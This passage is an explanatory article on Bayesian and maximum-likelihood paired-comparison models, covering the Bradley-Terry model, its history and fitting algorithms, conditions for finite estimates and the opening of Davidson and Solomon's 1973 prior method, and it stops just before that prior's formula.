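# Bayesian paired-comparison models of preference: the Bradley-Terry model, the 1973 Davidson-Solomon method and learning from pairwise judgements

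## What a paired comparison is and how it yields a scale

A paired comparison is a judgement of which of two items is better. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot why her bread will not rise, reads two answers side by side and clicks on the one she prefers. Her click shows which answer she liked better, but not how much better or whether either answer was any good. A paired-comparison model uses many such judgements to estimate where each item lies on a common numerical scale.

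The best known of these models is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) lists applications ranging from wine tasting and typefaces to journal citations and college sports. Developers of large language models now use it to rank and train their systems, as *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes. Davidson and Solomon (1973), in *A Bayesian approach to paired comparison experimentation*, gave the model a Bayesian form by working out how to combine the judgements collected with what the experimenter believed beforehand.

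### Why people compare instead of giving marks

The woman with the flat loaf could have marked each answer out of ten, but marks require a measuring scale, and there is no natural one for the helpfulness of an answer or the taste of a pudding. Bradley, who came to the subject through taste testing, made this central to his case for the method in *Paired Comparisons* (1982). He also argued that people judge tastes and smells more easily when they have few samples in front of them and their senses are not tired. *A Bayesian Approach to Paired Comparison Experimentation* (Davidson and Solomon, 1972), the technical report that preceded their paper, adds that a panel often has to make very fine distinctions, and that looking at several things at once muddles those distinctions.

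Marks also vary from person to person, and the same person may mark more generously at some times than at others. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone noticed that a reader in a generous mood thinks better of both handwriting specimens, and that this shared increase cancels out when the two are compared. He also noticed that the judgements can move in opposite directions, because an unusually fine specimen can make the one beside it look worse than it would alone. These arguments come from tastings and laboratory psychology, and they do not prove that comparisons are better than marks for every purpose.

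A single comparison shows which item a judge prefers but not by how much. The margin can be estimated from how often judgements disagree when the comparison is repeated. Thurstone started from the fact that an observer who sees the same two specimens on several occasions does not always choose the same one. A and B lie far apart on the scale if judges pick A nine times in ten, and close together if they pick A eleven times in twenty. Perfectly consistent judges would give an order but no distances. As Thurstone noted in a companion article, *Three Psychophysical Laws*, his calculation uses proportions of similar judgements and needs no outside standard of correctness.

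### Worths and log-worths

The Bradley-Terry model gives each item $i$ a positive number $\pi_i$, its worth. When a judge compares $i$ with $j$, the probability that $i$ wins is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}.$$

An item of worth 3 beats an item of worth 1 with probability 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. Its odds of winning, the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, are 3 to 1, which is the ratio of the two worths.

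Many writers prefer the natural logarithm of the worth, the log-worth $\lambda_i = \ln \pi_i$, because it can take any value, positive or negative, and because it turns ratios into differences. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by $\pi_i$ gives

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\lambda_i - \lambda_j)}}.$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference $\lambda_i - \lambda_j$, an S-shaped curve that equals 0.5 when the difference is zero and flattens towards 0 and 1 at the ends. Worths of 3 and 1 correspond to log-worths of about 1.10 and 0, and the logistic function of their difference is 0.75, as before.

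Multiplying both worths by ten gives a probability of 30/(30 + 10), which is still 0.75. The probability depends only on the ratio of the worths, or equivalently on the difference between their logarithms, so the scale has no fixed zero and one must be set by convention. Bradley made the worths add up to one. Fang and colleagues mention two other conventions, which are making the log-worths add up to zero and setting one chosen item's log-worth to zero. The choice is harmless as long as nobody treats the worths as measures of absolute quality. A pair of useless answers about bread and a pair of excellent ones can have the same worths if judges split three to one in both cases.

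With $t$ items there are $t$ worths, but the convention fixes one of them once the others are known, so the model has only $t - 1$ free values. The number of pairs is $t(t-1)/2$, which grows much faster. Four items make six pairs and require three values, while a hundred items make 4,950 pairs and require 99. Davidson and Solomon compared the model with a looser one, the multi-binomial model, which gives every pair its own probability. Under that model, the only evidence about A against C comes from direct comparisons of the two. Each pair is in effect a separate experiment, which Davidson and Solomon thought unrealistic in most situations.

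Under the Bradley-Terry model, results for some pairs help predict results for others. If A beats B with odds of 3 to 1, and B beats C with odds of 3 to 1, then worths of 9, 3 and 1 reproduce both odds. They also give A a probability of 9/10 of beating C, even if no judge has compared the two. The odds of A over C are the product of the other two odds, 3 × 3 = 9. Hamilton and colleagues credit the statistician I. J. Good with observing in 1955 that this multiplication is enough to yield the whole model. A short version of the argument takes any item $r$ as a reference and defines the worth $\pi_i$ of item $i$ as the odds of $i$ over $r$. If odds multiply along a chain, the odds of $i$ over $k$ equal the odds of $i$ over $r$ times the odds of $r$ over $k$. That product is $\pi_i / \pi_k$, which is the Bradley-Terry formula written as odds.

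The model assumes that judges' odds multiply, so the odds of preferring A to C equal the odds of preferring A to B times the odds of preferring B to C. This assumption lets 99 numbers describe all 4,950 pairs among 100 items, but it may not fit judges' actual preferences.

### The formula as a consequence of noisy impressions

Another way to derive the formula is to model the judge's impressions. Thurstone supposed that the impression an item makes on a person varies from one look to the next. He called whatever happens in the observer the "discriminal process" and declined to say whether it was psychical, neural or chemical. In modern notation, item $i$ produces an impression $X_i = \lambda_i + \varepsilon_i$, where $\lambda_i$ is its fixed position on the scale and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise that changes with each look. The judge picks the item whose impression is larger at that moment. Economists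 call this a random utility model. It does not yet specify the distribution of the noise.

Thurstone chose the normal distribution, the bell curve. The simplest of his five cases, Case V, gives every item the same amount of noise and treats the impressions as independent. The difference between two such impressions is also normal, with a standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$ times that of either one. The distance between two items is therefore the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the observed proportion of wins, multiplied by $\sqrt{2}$. A proportion of 0.75 corresponds to 0.674 standard deviations, so the items lie about 0.95 units apart, where one unit is the standard deviation of a single impression.

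He wrote that the normal distribution was not an assumption for a single observer, because he defined the scale as whatever spacing of the items makes the impressions normal. But he also thought that data could show this to be a bad definition, and he suggested trying triangular and other distributions to see whether they fitted better.

One such alternative is the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve with a long right tail. With Gumbel noise the Bradley-Terry formula comes out exactly. If item $j$'s impressions follow a Gumbel curve that peaks at $\lambda_j$, the probability that an impression falls below a level $x$ is $F_j(x) = \exp(-\pi_j e^{-x})$, where $\pi_j = e^{\lambda_j}$. Item $i$ wins when its own impression lands at some level $x$ and $j$'s falls below that level. Adding up over all levels gives

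$$p_{ij} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} F_j(x)\,F_i'(x)\,dx = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \pi_i e^{-x} e^{-(\pi_i + \pi_j)e^{-x}}\,dx = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}.$$

In the last step, moving the factor $\pi_i/(\pi_i + \pi_j)$ outside the integral leaves the Gumbel density of an item whose worth is $\pi_i + \pi_j$. That density integrates to one, so the integral equals $\pi_i/(\pi_i + \pi_j)$.

Hamilton and colleagues describe an explanation that Thompson and Singh gave in 1967 for why impressions might follow a Gumbel curve. In this account, each sensation arises from many small stimuli. If the judge registers their average, the noise is approximately normal and Thurstone's model follows. If the judge registers only the strongest, the noise is approximately Gumbel, at least when the stimuli follow one of several common distributions, and the Bradley-Terry model follows. The explanation would be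 hard to test on an actual judge.

The choice between the Bradley-Terry model and Thurstone's makes little practical difference. They differ only in the S-shaped curve that turns distances into probabilities. *Paired comparison model*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, describes the step from Thurstone's model to Bradley-Terry as replacing the normal density with the logistic density. Suppose we stretch the two scales so that both models give 0.75 for items one step apart. At two steps, the Bradley-Terry model gives 0.90 and Thurstone's gives 0.91. At three steps, they give 0.964 and 0.979, so an upset happens about once in 28 comparisons under the first and about once in 46 under the second. An experimenter would need a great many comparisons between unequal items to tell the models apart. Bradley reports that they give very similar results in applications, and cites a 1958 comparison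 on test data about typewriter carbon papers. He preferred the logistic version because more people had extended it.

### Zermelo, Bradley and Terry, and Luce

The formula predates its derivation from the Gumbel distribution. It first appeared in a paper on chess by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, usually dated 1929, two years after Thurstone's article. Zermelo called the worths *Spielstärken*, or playing strengths. Little work on the subject followed for about a quarter of a century. Bradley and Terry, unaware of Zermelo's work, rediscovered the formula in 1952 by extending the two-item case, an approach Bradley later described as heuristic. In one of their small examples, two tasters compared roast pork from hogs on different diets. Lester Ford independently proposed the formula in 1957.

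In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce reached it from a general principle about choice, and some writers therefore speak of the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. Luce's choice axiom concerns a person who picks one item from a set of any size. It requires that the relative chances of two items stay the same whatever else is on offer. In symbols, if $p_T(i)$ is the probability of choosing $i$ from the full set $T$, then the probability of choosing it from a smaller set $S$ is

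$$p_S(i) = \frac{p_T(i)}{\sum_{k \in S} p_T(k)}.$$

Suppose people choosing among three answers take A 60 per cent of the time, and B and C 20 per cent each. If C is no longer available, the axiom implies that A beats B with probability 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The choice probabilities from the full set, or any positive multiple of them, can serve as the worths, and applying the axiom to a set of two answers gives the Bradley-Terry formula.

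The axiom has a well-known weakness. A commuter who is indifferent between a car and a red bus takes each half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus, identical except for colour. Intuitively, the car should keep its half and the buses should split the other half. But the axiom requires equal thirds, because the car and the red bus must keep their even odds and the two buses are equally attractive. This particular problem arises only with three or more options, so it does not occur when judges see two items at a time.

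### The order that a scale imposes

What the model does require of pairs goes by the name of strong stochastic transitivity. Take any three items. If $i$ is at least as likely as not to beat $j$, and $j$ is at least as likely as not to beat $k$, then $i$ must beat $k$ at least as often as the larger of those two probabilities:

$$p_{ij} \ge \tfrac12 \ \text{ and } \ p_{jk} \ge \tfrac12 \quad \Longrightarrow \quad p_{ik} \ge \max(p_{ij},\, p_{jk}).$$

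A weaker version asks only that $p_{ik}$ be at least one half.

The Bradley-Terry model satisfies the strong version. If $p_{ij}$ and $p_{jk}$ are both at least one half, then $\pi_i \ge \pi_j \ge \pi_k$. Replacing $\pi_j$ with $\pi_k$ in $p_{ij} = \pi_i/(\pi_i + \pi_j)$ gives $p_{ik}$ and does not increase the denominator, so $p_{ik} \ge p_{ij}$. Replacing $\pi_j$ with $\pi_i$ in $p_{jk} = \pi_j/(\pi_j + \pi_k)$ also gives $p_{ik}$, and an item's chance against a fixed opponent rises with its worth, so $p_{ik} \ge p_{jk}$. Thurstone's Case V also satisfies the condition, as does any model in which the probability depends only on the difference between two positions on a line and rises with it.

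The Bradley-Terry model is stricter than either weak or strong transitivity. If A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.75 each, then A beats C with probability at least 0.5 under weak transitivity, at least 0.75 under strong transitivity, and exactly 0.90 under the Bradley-Terry model. Data can therefore be consistent with an ordering and still contradict the model. Preferences can also form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and then no scale can represent them. Davidson and Solomon remarked that the strong condition is not necessarily warranted in every situation.

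### The Bayesian terms, with a coin

So far we have calculated probabilities from worths, but an experimenter has to infer the worths from judgements. The Bayesian method of doing this has a few terms of its own, which are easiest to learn from the example of a coin.

A coin lands heads with unknown probability $\theta$, and ten tosses give seven heads. The likelihood is the probability of that result as a function of $\theta$. It is proportional to $\theta^7(1-\theta)^3$ and is highest at $\theta = 0.7$. This value is the maximum likelihood estimate, which makes the observed tosses most probable and uses no prior beliefs about coins.

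A prior is a probability distribution that expresses someone's opinion about the coin before the tosses. Someone who thinks the coin is probably near fair might choose a prior proportional to $\theta^5(1-\theta)^5$, which peaks at 0.5. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the product so that its total probability is one. The result is the posterior, the distribution of belief after the tosses. Here it is proportional to $\theta^{12}(1-\theta)^8$ and peaks at 12/20 = 0.6, between the prior's 0.5 and the data's 0.7.

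The posterior has the same mathematical form as the prior, with different exponents. A prior with this property is called a conjugate prior, and it saves a good deal of computation because updating it only requires adding counts. For the coin, the conjugate family is the beta distribution. The prior's exponents can also be interpreted as counts of imaginary tosses, here five heads and five tails, and the 1973 paper applies the same interpretation to worths.

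A prior matters most when data are scarce. If a coin lands heads on all three tosses, the maximum likelihood estimate of $\theta$ is 1, which implies that the coin can never land tails. Few people would believe that of an ordinary coin. With the prior above, the posterior is proportional to $\theta^8(1-\theta)^5$ and peaks at 8/13, or about 0.62.

The Bradley-Terry model treats a judge's choice between items $i$ and $j$ as a coin toss in which $i$ wins with probability $\theta = \pi_i/(\pi_i + \pi_j)$, where $\pi_i$ and $\pi_j$ are the items' worths. With three or more items, these probabilities are linked because each item's worth affects every pair that includes it. A Bayesian treatment of the model therefore needs a joint prior over all the worths.

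### Davidson and Solomon

Roger Davidson took his doctorate at Florida State University in 1966 with a thesis on paired comparisons, according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Roger R. Davidson*. Bradley had founded the statistics department there, and he and Davidson extended the Bradley-Terry model to judgements on several characteristics at once in a joint report, *Multivariate Paired Comparisons*. Daniel Solomon had been at Cornell University since 1968 and later headed its Biometrics Unit; his research was mostly in population and community ecology, according to the National Institute of Statistical Sciences' page *Daniel L. Solomon*. Davidson and Solomon's 1973 paper in *Biometrika* aimed to estimate preference probabilities and worths from an experimenter's prior beliefs together with the observed judgements, and to rank the items.

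## Collecting comparisons and fitting the model without a prior

Before adding prior beliefs, an experimenter has to collect judgements and fit the model to them alone. This usually gives a sensible scale, but in a small experiment a single judgement can leave the model without any finite estimate.

### Which pairs to show and who should judge them

The model does not require every pair to be shown equally often, though Bradley considers that design more efficient when the experimenter cares equally about all the items. His main example is a taste test of four variations of one product. Tasters compared the first two variations 140 times and four other pairs between 54 and 63 times each, but nobody compared the third variation with the fourth. The fitted worths, scaled to add up to one, are 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143. The third variation therefore has an estimated probability of 0.229/(0.229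 + 0.143) = 0.62 of beating the fourth, based entirely on how those two did against the others.

The experimenter needs a chain of comparisons linking any two items. If tasters compare soups only with soups and puddings only with puddings, no number of tastings will put both on one scale. For the same reason, two separate studies can share a scale only if at least one item appears in both, as Cattelan points out in *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012).

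The choice of judges matters because the standard calculations treat all judgements as independent. In Cattelan's running example, 303 students in Vienna compared six foreign universities. Each judged all fifteen pairs, except that 91 overlooked the choice between Paris and Milan. A student who wants to live in London will probably choose it in all five pairs that include it, so we learn less about students in general from those five answers than from the answers of five different students. Using a new judge for every comparison avoids this problem but costs more. Cattelan reviews models that allow for the dependence and describes them as more realistic but numerically difficult.

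### Whether to allow ties

The Bradley-Terry formula has only two outcomes, so a judge who sees no difference has to guess. If the experimenter allows the answer "no preference", the simplest way to handle it is to count half a win for each item. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, note that this breaks the assumption of a two-sided coin toss but can work well when the aim is only to estimate strengths. The Vienna survey supports this. About 11 per cent of its answers were "no preference", and Cattelan fitted Thurstone's model both with half-wins and with a separate category for ties. With Stockholm fixed at zero, London's estimate was 0.98 with half-wins and 1.00 with the separate category, Paris's was 0.56 and 0.57, and the order of the six universities did not change. Cattelan expects larger differences when ties are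 more common.

Half-wins cannot predict how often judges will see no difference. Two extensions of the model do, each with one extra parameter. In 1967 Rao and Kupper proposed

$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \theta\pi_j}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{(\theta^2 - 1)\,\pi_i\pi_j}{(\pi_i + \theta\pi_j)(\pi_j + \theta\pi_i)}, \qquad \theta > 1.$$

Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, explains their reasoning. The judge perceives the difference between two log-worths with some error and reports a tie when the perceived difference is smaller than $\ln\theta$.

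Davidson, later the co-author of the 1973 paper, published an alternative in 1970:

$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{\pi_i}{D_{ij}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\sqrt{\pi_i\pi_j}}{D_{ij}}, \qquad \nu \ge 0.$$

The denominator $D_{ij} = \pi_i + \pi_j + \nu\sqrt{\pi_i\pi_j}$ makes the probabilities of a win, a loss and a tie add up to one. Ties are most likely between items of equal worth and become less likely as the worths move apart. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, writes $2\nu$ where others write $\nu$, so published values of this parameter are not always comparable.

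Suppose that equally good items tie a third of the time, which requires $\theta = 2$ in Rao and Kupper's model and $\nu = 1$ in Davidson's. For worths of 3 and 1, Rao and Kupper's model gives the stronger item a 0.60 chance of winning, a 0.14 chance of losing and a 0.26 chance of a tie. Davidson's gives 0.52, 0.17 and 0.30. If we set the ties aside, the stronger item's odds are 4.2 to 1 under Rao and Kupper's model and exactly 3 to 1 under Davidson's. In Davidson's model, the ratio of worths therefore still gives the odds of winning when the judge expresses a preference, as in the original model. Yan (2014) observes in *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* that, when all pairs meet equally often, Davidson's model also ranks items in the same order as the familiar scoring rule of two points for a win and one for a tie.

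Both models assume that every item has the same tendency to tie. Butler and Whelan mention a 1990 study in which some chess players drew more often than others, even after allowing for their opponents' strength. They also describe a version with a separate tie parameter for each item.

### The order of presentation

A taster may prefer the first pudding because it came first, and a reader may favour the answer on the left of the screen. Davidson and Beaver dealt with this in 1977 by multiplying the worth of the first item by a factor $\gamma$. When $i$ comes first,

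$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{\gamma\pi_i}{\gamma\pi_i + \pi_j}.$$

The first item has an advantage when $\gamma$ is above one and a disadvantage when it is below one. With $\gamma = 1.5$, the first of two equally good items wins 60 per cent of the time. At the same $\gamma$, an item of worth 3 beats an item of worth 1 with probability 0.82 when it comes first and 0.67 when it comes second.

If the experimenter always shows A before B, and has no other data, the judgements determine only the product $\gamma\pi_A/\pi_B$, so the analyst can't tell whether A won on quality or on position. Showing each pair in both orders separates the two effects. It also limits the error if the analyst ignores order. With equal numbers of each order, the item of worth 3 in the example wins 74.2 per cent of the time overall, or odds of 2.9 to 1 instead of 3 to 1.

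The same model can include both ties and order effects. When $i$ comes first, the probabilities of a win for $i$, a win for $j$ and a tie are in the ratio $\gamma\pi_i : \pi_j : \nu\sqrt{\pi_i\pi_j}$. If position matters more for some items than for others, Butler and Whelan suggest treating "A shown first" and "A shown second" as two items, which doubles the number of worths to estimate.

### The likelihood and the fitting equations

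From here on, judges must choose and order has no effect. Let $w_{ij}$ be the number of times $i$ beat $j$, and let $n_{ij} = w_{ij} + w_{ji}$ be the number of times judges compared the two. The score $s_i$ is the total number of comparisons that $i$ won. If the judgements are independent, the likelihood is the product of the probabilities of all the choices that judges made. Each win by $i$ contributes a factor $\pi_i$ to the numerator, and each comparison of $i$ with $j$ contributes a factor $\pi_i + \pi_j$ to the denominator, so

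$$L = \frac{\prod_i \pi_i^{\,s_i}}{\prod_{i<j} (\pi_i + \pi_j)^{n_{ij}}}.$$

The likelihood depends on the individual results $w_{ij}$ only through the scores, so the scores and comparison counts contain all the information in the data about the worths. Statisticians call this property sufficiency.

Suppose that judges compare three responses to the question about bread, with four comparisons per pair:

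| | Wins over A | Wins over B | Wins over C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| B | 1 | – | 3 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 1 | – | 1 |

Another set of results would give the same scores. A could beat B 4–0 and lose once to C, while B beats C 4–0. It looks odd that C beats the best response but never the middle one, yet the Bradley-Terry model gives the same worths in both cases. The detailed results are useful only for checking whether the model fits.

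To find the maximum likelihood estimate, take the logarithm of $L$ and set its derivative with respect to each $\pi_i$ to zero:

$$\frac{s_i}{\pi_i} - \sum_{j \ne i} \frac{n_{ij}}{\pi_i + \pi_j} = 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad s_i = \sum_{j \ne i} n_{ij}\,\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}.$$

The right-hand side of the second equation is item $i$'s expected number of wins under the model, which is the sum of its probabilities of winning each of its comparisons. The best-fitting worths are therefore those for which every item's score equals its expected number of wins.

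With three responses we can solve the equations almost by hand. B won four of its eight comparisons, so $4p_{BA} + 4p_{BC} = 4$. It follows that $p_{BC} = 1 - p_{BA} = p_{AB}$, which means that the odds of A over B equal the odds of B over C. If those odds are $r$, the odds of A over C are $r^2$, and A's score of 7 requires

$$\frac{r}{1+r} + \frac{r^2}{1+r^2} = \frac{7}{4}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad r^3 - 3r^2 - 3r - 7 = 0.$$

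The only positive solution is $r = 4.135$. The fitted probabilities are 0.805 for both A over B and B over C, and 0.945 for A over C. With B's log-worth set to zero, A's is 1.42 and C's is −1.42.

These probabilities differ from the raw proportions of 0.75, 1.00 and 0.75. C never beat A, but C beat B once and B beat A once, so the fitted model gives C some chance of beating A. Because A won every comparison with C, the estimated gaps between A and B and between B and C are also wider.

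### Solving the equations by repetition

With more items there is generally no formula for the solution. Zermelo gave a procedure in 1929 that approaches it in rounds, and Ford proved in 1957 that it converges when the estimates exist:

1. Give every item a worth of 1.
2. For each item $i$, add up $n_{ij}/(\pi_i + \pi_j)$ over all its opponents $j$.
3. Divide the item's score by this sum. The result is its new worth.
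4. Rescale the worths if convenient, and return to step 2 until they stop changing.

In the example, every sum in the first round is 4/2 + 4/2 = 4, so the new worths are 7/4, 4/4 and 1/4. With these worths, the probability that A beats B is 0.636. It rises to 0.702 in the second round, 0.740 in the third and 0.776 in the fifth, and eventually converges to 0.805.

Hunter explains why no round can make the fit worse. The term $-n_{ij}\ln(\pi_i + \pi_j)$ makes the log-likelihood awkward to maximize because it ties the items together. Zermelo's procedure in effect replaces the logarithm with its tangent line at the current worths. The resulting function equals the true log-likelihood at those worths and never exceeds it elsewhere. It also splits into a separate problem for each item, whose solution is step 3. Moving to the peak of this function therefore cannot reduce the true log-likelihood.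 The log-likelihood has a single peak when written in terms of log-worths, so the procedure cannot get stuck on a lower one.

The procedure is reliable but slow. Newman rearranged the same equations into a different update,

$$\pi_i \leftarrow \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\,p_{ji}}{\sum_j w_{ji}/(\pi_i + \pi_j)},$$

where $p_{ji}$ is the probability that $j$ beats $i$ at the current worths. He proved that this update reaches the same estimates. On simulated tournaments with 1,000 players and 50,000 games, Zermelo's version needed about 1,270 rounds and Newman's 12. On five real data sets without ties the gain was smaller, between 3.4 and 41 times. In the three-response example, two rounds of Newman's update already give 0.815, 0.947 and 0.802. It should update one item at a time and use each new value immediately. Fang and colleagues report a 2026 result that updating all the items at once can make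 it diverge when the items fall into two groups and nearly all comparisons are between the groups.

### One vote that leaves no finite estimate

If A had also won the one vote it lost, it would have beaten both B and C 4–0. With B still beating C 3–1, the scores would be 8, 3 and 1. A's expected number of wins must equal 8, so A must beat both opponents with probability exactly 1, and no finite worth achieves that. A larger worth for A always fits better. If we hold B and C at worths of 3 and 1, the probability of the observed sequence of choices is 0.025 when A's worth is 10, 0.090 when it is 100 and 0.104 when it is 1,000. The probability keeps rising towards 0.105 without reaching it.

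As A's worth grows, B's expected wins against A approach zero. B's equation then reduces to $4p_{BC} = 3$, so the fitted probability that B beats C becomes 0.75.

| | Observed | Fitted | Observed after the flip | Fitted after the flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.75 | 0.805 | 1.00 | approaches 1 |
| A over C | 1.00 | 0.945 | 1.00 | approaches 1 |
| B over C | 0.75 | 0.805 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

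Flipping the vote for B over A also lowered the estimate for B over C, because that vote had been evidence of B's strength and A has now won every comparison with B or C.

Zermelo's procedure produces no error when this happens. On the changed data, its odds for A over B are 2.7, 4.5, 6.5 and 8.4 to 1 after the first four rounds, and they keep rising by about 2 each round. A program that stops after a hundred rounds will give odds of roughly 200 to 1, a number that depends on its stopping rule and not on the judges. With Newman's update the failure is at least visible, because A has no losses and the formula divides by zero in the first round.

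Eight wins in eight votes are also too little evidence for an infinite worth, because an item that wins each comparison with probability 0.8 still has a 17 per cent chance of winning all eight. Davidson and Solomon's prior keeps the estimate finite by adding imaginary comparisons, some of which A loses.

Ford found the exact condition for finite, unique estimates. However we split the items into two groups, each group must have a member that beat a member of the other. Hunter explains why. If no item in one group was compared with an item in the other, the data don't fix the two groups' worths relative to each other. If there were such comparisons and one group won them all, doubling all the worths in that group raises the likelihood, however many times we do it. Equivalently, if we draw an arrow from each winner to the item it beat, we must be able to follow arrows from any item to any other.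 In the original data C beat B and B beat A, so there is a route from C to A. The flipped vote removes the only arrow into A, so the condition fails when A is in one group and B and C are in the other.

The condition can fail even if every item has both won and lost. Bradley imagines that the tasters in his example had always preferred variations 2 and 3 to variations 1 and 4. All four variations would still have some wins and some losses, but the worths of 1 and 4 would fall to zero relative to the other two. The variations within each group could still be compared with each other. Variation 2 would beat variation 3 with an estimated probability of 46/63 = 0.73, based only on their direct comparisons.

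### How few comparisons are enough

Nobody can show judges every pair among thousands of items, so theorists have asked how many pairs can be left out. They usually study a random graph, in which each of $n$ items is a point and each pair appears in the data independently with probability $p$. If $p is very small, the model can't be fitted to all the items because some will have no comparisons. The chance that a given item has none is about $e^{-pn}$, so the expected number of such items is about $ne^{-pn}$. This goes to zero only if $pn$ stays sufficiently above $\log n$ (the natural logarithm), so the threshold is $p = (\log n)/n$.

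Fang and colleagues describe how successive results for maximum likelihood reached this threshold. In 1999 Simons and Yao showed that if judges compare every pair, the largest error in any item's log-worth goes to zero as $n$ grows. Han and co-authors reduced the requirement in 2020 to $p$ of the order of $(\log n)^3/n$, and Chen and co-authors reduced it in 2022 to the order of $(\log n)/n$, the best possible rate. For 1,000 items, $(\log n)^3$ is about 330 opponents per item and $\log n$ is about 7. Valid confidence intervals need slightly denser data, with a higher power of $\log n$.

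"Of the order of" leaves out a constant factor, so seven opponents each may not be enough. An item that beats each of seven opponents with probability 0.9, in one comparison each, goes unbeaten 48 per cent of the time. The 32 teams of the National Football League each meet 13 opponents in a season, well above the logarithm of 32, which is 3.5. Yan reports that Ford's condition still failed in both 2007 and 2008, and in 2008 the Detroit Lions won no games.

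Most real comparison data are also less evenly spread than a random graph. Fang and colleagues compared a simulated graph of 1,000 items and 16,481 comparisons with a tennis data set of 1,103 players and 125,137 matches. They measured the spectral gap, which is close to zero when a graph is almost split into separate pieces. It was 0.665 for the simulation but only 0.053 for tennis, because players from distant eras never meet. A general theory for such uneven graphs remains an open problem. The results also assume that the choice of pairs does not depend on the worths, which may not hold when the experimenter picks each new pair based on earlier votes.

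Some data sets fall far below any such threshold. HH-RLHF, a collection of human judgements for training language models, has about 160,000 comparisons among 320,000 responses, so a typical response appears only once. Developers cannot estimate a separate worth for each response, so they fit a shared function that computes a score from the text.

### How to detect a failed fit

An analyst can start by looking for items with no wins or no losses, but that check misses cases like Bradley's two groups. Butler and Whelan give a complete test. For every pair of items, the analyst checks whether a chain of wins leads from the first to the second and whether another leads back. If both chains exist, the fitted probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. If only one exists, the item at its start has a fitted probability of 1 of beating the other. If neither exists, the data do not determine the probability.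 After the flipped vote, chains lead from A to B and C but none leads back, while B and C are linked in both directions. The analyst can then drop the comparisons whose fitted probability is 0 or 1 and fit the rest as usual, which again gives 0.75 for B over C.

If the procedure reaches its limit on the number of rounds, that is another sign that the estimates may not exist. Butler and Whelan regard this as the usual reason, but the procedure can also be slow when the estimates do exist. Newman needed about 2,410 rounds of Zermelo's procedure for one such case, data on 15 captive wolves.

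If the data fail the test, many analysts remove the items responsible. Newman left out three of 66 vervet monkeys and kept only the largest group of national football teams that satisfied the condition. Removal is harmless if the aim is to compare algorithms, as his was. It is less suitable for choosing the best response, because an unbeaten response would be among the first removed. Cattelan mentions two methods that keep such an item and give it a finite worth, one that penalises extreme estimates and one that corrects the bias of maximum likelihood. The second is available in BradleyTerry2, a package for the statistical language R, according to its guide, *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025).

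## Stating prior beliefs as imaginary comparisons: the 1973 method

The experimenter can keep an unbeaten response by adding something she already believes, for example that no answer about bread would win every vote forever. Davidson and Solomon worked out how to express such a belief as imaginary wins and losses and combine it with the real votes. The formulas and quotations below come from their 1972 technical report, Cornell's BU-426-M. They describe the same two models and the same kind of prior in different words in the abstract of their 1973 paper.

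### A separate probability for every pair

The 1972 text starts with the multi-binomial model. Each pair's probability $p_{ij}$ gets the same kind of prior as the coin had earlier:

$$f(p_{ij}) \propto p_{ij}^{\,w^0_{ij}}\,(1-p_{ij})^{\,w^0_{ji}}.$$

Here $w^0_{ij}$ is the number of imaginary comparisons in which $i$ beats $j$, and the superscript zero marks a prior quantity. In standard notation this prior is Beta$(w^0_{ij}+1,\ w^0_{ji}+1)$, because the parameters of a beta distribution are one larger than its exponents. Yan omits the $+1$ terms when he summarises the method. The density peaks at $w^0_{ij}/n^0_{ij}$, the share of imaginary comparisons that $i$ wins, where $n^0_{ij}$ is the number of imaginary comparisons of the pair.

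Real votes add to the exponents. After the flipped vote, A had beaten B 4–0. Adding one imaginary win for each makes this 5–1, and the posterior peaks at 5/6, or about 0.83, instead of at 1.

So this model avoids the infinite odds, but it has two other weaknesses. One is that votes on one pair still don't affect the estimate for any other, because the prior, like the likelihood, has a separate factor for each pair. Even if A beats B in 90 votes out of 100 and B beats C in 90 out of 100, the posterior for A against C stays the same as its prior until somebody compares the two. Davidson and Solomon conceded that this independence "may be undesirable", but noted that it suits a model that treats every pair as its own experiment.

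The model also does not guarantee a ranking. If the combined counts are 4–2 for A over B, 4–2 for B over C and 4–2 for C over A, the most probable values are all 0.67, so A is preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Davidson and Solomon considered allowing only sets of probabilities that satisfy weak or strong stochastic transitivity. The analyst sets the prior to zero for all other sets and scales up the rest to total one.

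Requiring transitivity can rule out much of the prior. With three items and a flat prior on each probability, two of the eight possible patterns of which item is favoured in each pair are circular, so weak transitivity keeps three quarters of the prior. Strong transitivity also requires the top item's probability of beating the bottom one to be the largest of the three. This holds in a third of the remaining cases, which leaves one quarter of the prior. With ten items, even weak transitivity keeps only about one part in ten million.

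Estimation is also awkward, because the average of two acceptable sets of probabilities may be unacceptable. Suppose one set gives A over B 0.9, B over C 0.9 and C over A 0.4, and another gives 0.4, 0.9 and 0.9. The first ranks the items A, B, C and the second ranks them B, C, A. Their average is 0.65, 0.9 and 0.65, which favours A over B, B over C and C over A, forming a circle. An analyst therefore cannot simply average over the posterior. Davidson and Solomon wrote that the problem needs complicated optimization techniques, and they moved on to the Bradley-Terry model, which has neither weakness.

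### The prior for the worths

For the Bradley-Terry model, they took the likelihood and put imaginary counts in place of the real ones:

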